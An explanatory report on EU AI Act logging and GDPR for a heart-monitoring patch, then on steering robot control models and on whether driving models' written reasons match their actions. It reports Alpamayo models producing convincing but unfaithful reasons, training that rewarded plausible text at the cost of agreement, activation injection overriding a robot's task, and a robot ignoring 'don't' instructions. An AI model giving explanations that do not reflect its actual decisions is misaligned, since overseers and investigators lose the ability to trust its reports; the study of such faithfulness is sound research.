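The log contains health data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects especially strictly. Companies may collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as they need it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires them to keep logs for at least six months. However, Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, allows other EU law, particularly data protection law, to set a different period.

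If a wearer asks after two months for all their data to be deleted, the GDPR lets the manufacturer keep data that it has a legal obligation to keep, which would probably cover the 64-byte records. Keeping the complete heart signal would be much harder to defend, because Article 12 does not mention raw data and the log's purposes rarely require all of it. Short records and a limited number of clips are therefore easier to justify legally and cheaper to store.

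Deletion can also conflict with the hash chain, since the chain value cannot be recalculated once a record's content is removed. One solution is to encrypt each day's records with a separate key and calculate the chain from the encrypted content. To delete a day's records, the manufacturer destroys every copy of that day's key, which makes the records unreadable but leaves the chain verifiable. Data-protection authorities may want the manufacturer to delete the encrypted records too, in which case it can keep only the signed chain values from the beginning and end of the deleted period, which still connect the parts on either side.

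The manufacturer should also store the wearer's name separately from the log and record who opens either one. Even without a name, a list of heart rates with exact times shows when a person sleeps and exercises.

### Standards that are still missing

Manufacturers usually show that they comply with a European product law by following harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to show why it falls short. In the Omnibus, the EU cites delays in these standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission also has to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together.

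Two international documents address many of the same topics. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging and was still a draft in 2025. ISO/IEC TS 6254 is the 2025 specification that adopts explainability as the umbrella term, and a manufacturer can use it to name the audience and purpose of an explanation. Publication by ISO and IEC does not by itself give either document a presumption of conformity. A company designing the patch now can take log fields from the draft standard but should keep a spare version number in the record format in case the fields change.

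National authorities are publishing advice in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisor, for example, devotes AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* to Article 14.

### Too much paperwork or too few rights

The medical technology industry objects to following two laws for one product. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) complains that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany but medical devices did not. The association wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* also expects the two sets of obligations to apply in parallel, and their practical scope to depend on later rules.

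The log, at half a megabyte a day, is a small part of that burden, and paperwork and waiting for an assessor are likely to be much larger parts. *Council, Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, points out that the patch would still go through one integrated assessment covering both laws. But it warns that the notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act. The Omnibus lets existing bodies assess AI systems for the time being, under certain conditions, and gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation. If many apply late, manufacturers could have finished products that nobody is authorised to assess.

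Team-NB also believes that moving medical devices to Section B would not have changed what developers must do, because the requirements would have moved into device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued the opposite while Parliament was considering the move, warning that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations. The EU's treatment of machinery supports part of each view. There, the Commission has to carry over Articles 8 to 15, which include logging, information and oversight, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, but not Article 26. If devices were moved in the same way, developers would face much the same requirements, but a clinic might lose its Article 26 duties to appoint overseers and keep logs unless device law imposed them separately.

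Other critics think the right to an explanation is too weak. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only systems in Annex III, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. It does not apply where another EU law already gives the same right. AlgoSoc takes this last condition to mean that the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions take precedence.

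If a clinic refuses to treat the wearer of the patch because the patch reported a normal rhythm, Article 86 doesn't apply, since the patch is high-risk as a medical device and not through Annex III. If a health insurer feeds the same records into an AI system that sets her premium, that system falls under Annex III and she may be entitled to an explanation. The insurer would explain how it set the premium but could leave out why the patch classified her heartbeat as it did.

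The consumer organisation BEUC successfully campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. The article's wording is less strict, requiring explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but setting no test of their faithfulness. The insurer could name "irregular heart rhythm" as a main element without checking whether a loose electrode had caused the reading. To challenge the premium, the wearer would need the signal quality and a clip of her heartbeat from that day. She can request both under the GDPR's right of access to personal data, if the patch recorded them and the manufacturer has not deleted them.

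## Reading and steering robot control models from the inside

The heart patch chooses among four labels, and a doctor can compare each one with the recorded signal. A robot arm that follows written instructions makes thousands of small movements, and nobody can check the reason for each. Researchers have instead tried to find out what such a robot's model is doing by measuring values inside it and changing them while the robot works, or by training the model to write out its reasons before it acts.

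### From pictures and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket", and often the current position of the robot's arm. It converts them into tokens, lists of numbers that each stand for a small piece of the input. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes the tokens in a series of layers. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, they change with every input.

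VLAs produce movements in different ways. OpenVLA generates a movement one token at a time, as a chatbot generates words. π0.5 passes its activations to a second network, the action expert, which starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a sequence of 50 movements.

To run such a model on its own computer, a robot first needs enough memory. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives the sizes of the first five models in the table, and NVIDIA gives the sizes of its Alpamayo driving models. The last column assumes 2 bytes per parameter and leaves out the working memory that every model also needs.

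| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 0.9 GB |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 1.8 GB |
| π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion each | 6 GB each |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 14 GB |
| Alpamayo 1 | 10.5 billion | 21 GB |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 68 GB |

SmolVLA would fit in the memory of a small robot's computer, and π0.5 in that of a larger embedded one. But a model that fits may still run too slowly, and much of the research uses desktop graphics cards. A desktop computer can sit beside a fixed robot arm, but a mobile robot would have to carry it and power it from a battery.

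### Observing and controlling a feature

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the control-theory ideas of observability and controllability to activations. A feature, in their terms, is anything measurable about the robot's behaviour, such as how high it lifts an object or which object it picks up. They define two properties:

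- A feature *ξ* is **feature-observable** at layer *ℓ* if a single function *f* gives its correct value from that layer's activations for every input: *f*(*x*) = *ξ*(*τ*), where *x* is the average of the layer's tokens and *τ* is the robot's trajectory.
- A feature is **feature-controllable** to a target set *C* at layer *ℓ* if a single function *g* can change that layer's activations so that, for every input, the new trajectory *τ*′ has *ξ*(*τ*′) in *C*.

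"Every input" means every input in a stated collection, so both properties depend on which situations someone chose to include. Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that neither property holds exactly in practice, and they report accuracy and success rates as evidence of how closely each one holds. Timing also matters, because when the arm starts to move, the activations may not yet show how it will grasp a mug, and changing them is useless once the fingers have closed.

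For *f* they use a linear observer, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

*ξ̂* = *W*ᵀ*x* + *b*

They find *W* and *b* by running the unmodified model on many examples and fitting the formula to the known values of the feature. For *g* they use an additive controller, which adds the smallest correction *u* that brings the estimate *ξ̂* into the permitted range:

*u* = (*ξ*max − *ξ̂*) × *W* / ‖*W*‖², if *ξ̂* is above the maximum

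*u* = (*ξ*min − *ξ̂*) × *W* / ‖*W*‖², if *ξ̂* is below the minimum

*u* = 0 otherwise

Suppose each token has only two numbers, and the observer estimates the lift in centimetres as 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 2. Two tokens, (1, 0) and (3, 2), have the average (2, 1), so the estimate is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 cm. If the maximum is 10 cm, the estimate has to fall by 2. Since ‖*W*‖² = 3² + 4² = 25, the correction is

*u* = −2 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.24, −0.32)

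The controller adds *u* to both tokens. Their average becomes (1.76, 0.68), and the new estimate is 5.28 + 2.72 + 2 = 10 cm. The correction has length 0.4, whereas changing only the first number would have required 0.67. A larger change is more likely to disturb the rest of the model's behaviour. If the estimate had been 9 cm, the controller would have left the tokens unchanged.

The arithmetic guarantees only that the estimate is 10 cm. How far the arm lifts the object depends on how well the observer works and how the later layers process the changed numbers, so the researchers also had to measure the arm's behaviour.

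### What steering achieved on a real arm

Buurmeijer and colleagues first tested the observers on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, using recorded data from simulated and real robots. They scored each observer by *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average. Estimates of the position of the robot's hand scored 0.81 to 1.00, and estimates of its orientation scored 0.53 to 0.99. Estimates of the robot's upcoming movements scored much lower, particularly on data from real robots.

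Most of these models can receive the arm's position as an input, so the high scores for position mainly show that this information is still present a few layers later. Estimating the arm's next movement is harder and more useful to a runtime monitor, which could then intervene before the arm moves.

For the steering tests, the researchers used π0.5 without retraining it. They compared their method with more explicit prompts and with value vectors, an earlier technique that overwrites selected values inside the model. The wine-bottle test used 100 simulated trials per method, and each of the others used 50 trials on a real arm:

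| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified model | Prompt | Value vectors | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

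These are large improvements, but the arm still put a finger in the coffee in 13 of 50 trials. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The blender and oven trials ended once the arm had handled the chosen object, so they did not test the whole task.

Another experiment, in simulation, required the arm to lift an object at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. Steering made the arm keep to these limits much more often, while prompts hardly helped. Clipping the commanded movement also worked well, with a 4 cm margin for the lower limit. Clipping is the better choice for a height limit because it takes a few lines of ordinary code and doesn't depend on anything inside the network. Steering is more useful for requirements such as "use the handle", which are hard to express as limits on movement.

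Steering added only about 1% to the computing time on a desktop graphics card. Generating 100 candidate movements and looking for one that met the height limit added 583% and still met the limits in fewer than 10% of trials.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues made a much more drastic change. They studied the first five models in the memory table and, as a control, a small model that takes no instructions. Their experiments cover more than 420,000 trials, nearly all simulated. The central one, activation injection, works as follows:

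1. The robot completes task A, such as moving a plush toy to a bowl, and the researchers record the activations at chosen layers.
2. The robot then faces a different scene and receives the instruction for task B, such as stacking two blocks.
3. At every time step, the researchers overwrite the activations at those layers with the recorded ones from task A.
4. They check whether the resulting movements point in a direction closer to the movements for A or to those for B.

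If the movements are closer to those for A, the injection has overridden task B. The main results leave out near ties, where the movements resemble A and B about equally. Including the ties changes some results considerably:

| Model | Success at task B | Override without near ties | Override with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
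| GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 57.0% | 6.7%, measured by the hand's velocity |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Injection reliably disrupts task B, but π0.5 is the only model in which it reliably produces task A by every measure shown. The models are also hard to compare because the researchers could overwrite only part of each layer's output on SmolVLA. Its lower rate may therefore reflect a weaker intervention rather than a sturdier design.

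They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. Injecting the block-stacking activations made the arm reach for the blocks in all 26 trials in which the instruction concerned the toy. The reverse worked in 18 of 26. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task, and injecting random numbers of the same overall size made it do so once in 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the injected arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials.

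Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, which would explain why they often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The injection results support this less strongly than they appear to. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers for all 50 movements. That leaves the model little to compute and comes close to playing back recorded commands, so the arm could hardly have gone anywhere else. Without injection, the arm went to the object's new position, so the unmodified model was evidently using its camera, at least for shifts of that size.

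### Instructions that the model encodes but hardly uses

The prompt experiments give clearer evidence about how the models use instructions and vision. Without an instruction, π0.5 still completed 31.6% of tasks in scenes that mostly revealed what to do, compared with 91.0% with the correct instruction. In scenes that allowed several goals, removing the instruction cut its success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. Results varied widely between models. In scenes that mostly revealed the task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of trials without an instruction, while SmolVLA succeeded in none of 500.

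When researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. An operator therefore can't rely on typing "don't pick up the knife" to prevent that action. ISO and IEC count a system as controllable only if it executes instructions, so the robot needs a stop switch that bypasses the language input.

Yet a linear classifier could identify the type of prompt from the models' late activations with over 99% accuracy. The activations contained this information even where it had little effect on the movement. Similarly, a classifier on the door camera might estimate the time of day from the brightness of the picture, although the time plays no part in recognising a face.

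Showing that a model *uses* a feature requires an intervention. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless words and then added one direction, calculated from the activations for the true instruction, at an early layer. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 trials, compared with 12 with the meaningless words alone and 6 with a random direction of the same size. The random direction serves as a control because a large enough disturbance changes any robot's behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not include this control among their baselines, although random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the specific behaviours they obtained.

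If pushing the activations in a certain direction makes the arm take the handle, engineers have found a way to steer it, but the unmodified model may not use that direction to choose its grasp. To test whether it does, they could remove the direction from the activations and see whether the model's normal choices change.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short text, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking", before they produce a path for the car. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive as saying the models let vehicles "explain their driving decisions". A passenger or investigator can read this text without access to the model's activations.

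*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early version, reports how long each step took on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Convert the pictures into tokens | 3.4 ms |
| Process the tokens | 16.5 ms |
| Write 40 tokens of reasons | 70 ms |
| Produce the path in five refinement steps | 8.8 ms |
| Total | 99 ms |

The model would take 29 ms without the text. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second travels 1.4 metres in the extra 70 ms. Each token takes 1.75 ms, so a fuller explanation of 100 tokens would raise the total to about 204 ms, twice the usual 100 ms limit that the paper cites. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) likewise identifies the reasoning as the main bottleneck.

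NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets, but IT-Online describes the models released in January 2026 as teachers for smaller models that would run in vehicles. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses those smaller models, and 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, an article on a Chinese technology site, identifies one as Alpamayo 2 Edge. The article reports a 48.9% improvement in the model's driving performance, but that figure does not show whether the model meets its deadline on a particular chip. NVIDIA (2026) has also extended Alpamayo from cars to robot navigation.

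### Whether the stated reason matches the action

To measure agreement, the Alpamayo-R1 team converted each planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left". A program then extracted the intended action from the text and compared the two. The score was 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either differed or the program could not interpret the text. A separate AI model graded the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. The team tested four ways of training a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

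| Training | Grade of the text | Agreement with the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, training the model to write better reasons made the text more convincing but less consistent with what the car would do, so a convincing explanation may not match the car's behavior. The improvement in the third row is partly expected, because the team rewarded the same kind of agreement that it then measured.

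Even perfect agreement would not show that a reason is faithful. If the text is "stop for the cyclist" and the car stops, the score is 1 even if the model responded only to the brake lights ahead, because the comparison covers only what the car does. The grade does cover causes, but it compares them with a reference explanation, so it measures plausibility.

The model's design makes this gap possible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's action expert can access the stored values for the pictures, the car's recent motion and the text. It can produce a good path from the pictures and motion while ignoring the text.

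*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests this by replacing the text. The researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5, a later version, contradictory reasons for the same scene, including reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration. The planned paths stayed nearly identical, and the researchers found that the text had no measurable influence in any configuration.

Ignoring a false instruction to brake hard may be good driving, and a text can describe a decision correctly without having caused it. Other tests found incorrect descriptions. In one example from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), altering the picture changed Alpamayo-1.5's text from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle. The planned path stayed about the same, so at least one of the texts was wrong.

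Training with reasons may still improve the driving. In difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1's predicted paths came 12% closer to the human driver's than those of a version trained without reasons. If that benefit comes from the training and not from generating the text while driving, a car could skip the text and save 70 ms. Engineers could test this by running the same model with the text left blank. A car that generates reasons should log them as one more output. An investigator should not treat "stopped for the cyclist" as evidence of the cause until a test with the cyclist removed from the image supports it.

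### What a safety case would need

A manufacturer of a kitchen robot might want to cite steering as evidence that the robot never puts a finger in a hot drink. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety and suggest combining it with filters that limit the robot's actions. The manufacturer would need evidence on several points that the published experiments do not settle before steering could support a safety case.

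Quantisation is the most immediate concern for an edge device. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test a quantised model, and an observer fitted to the trained model may be wrong for the deployed one. In the two-number example, suppose rounding shifts the average from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.9) while the arm still lifts the object 12 cm. The observer now estimates 11.3 cm, so the controller corrects by 1.3 cm instead of 2 cm, and the lift exceeds the limit by 0.7 cm. Heat maps for small image networks also changed after compression to 8 bits, even when accuracy barely changed.

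Small changes in the activations can greatly affect task success. Grant and colleagues replaced some of π0.5's activations with an approximation that captured over 95% of their variation but averaged out the differences between the 50 movements. Average success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The manufacturer should therefore fit the observer on the robot's own computer and refit it after every model update. It should also log the observer's version, each estimate and each correction. Without these records, an investigator could not tell whether the model or the steering had moved the arm.

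The robot will also encounter mugs that nobody tested. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers for their real-arm tests to 50 trials of the unmodified model on the same tasks, which gives little evidence of how the observers would perform with a glass mug, a left-handed layout or a kitchen at night. Testers should vary these conditions and record how often the observer is wrong, because the controller does nothing when a wrong estimate falls within the permitted range.

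Steering can have side effects even when it achieves its aim. Suppose the speed of the robot's hand, in centimetres per second, depends on the same two activations, with weights of −50 and 0. The correction (−0.24, −0.32), which lowers the lift by 2 cm, also makes the hand 12 cm per second faster. This side effect disappears only if the two sets of weights are at right angles. Testers should compare speed, grip force, distance from people and the number of failed tasks with and without steering. A separate limiter on speed and force that does not use the model's activations would contain the side effects that testers miss.

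Finally, another laboratory should repeat the experiments. The two studies, from different universities, both changed what π0.5 did on a real arm, which supports the general idea. But they used different interventions, and neither repeated the other's tests. A replication for the kitchen robot should use its own arm and deployed model, and set the permitted failure rate in advance. For a limit of 1%, testers would need about 300 grasps without a failure, as with the factory camera's 300 pictures.
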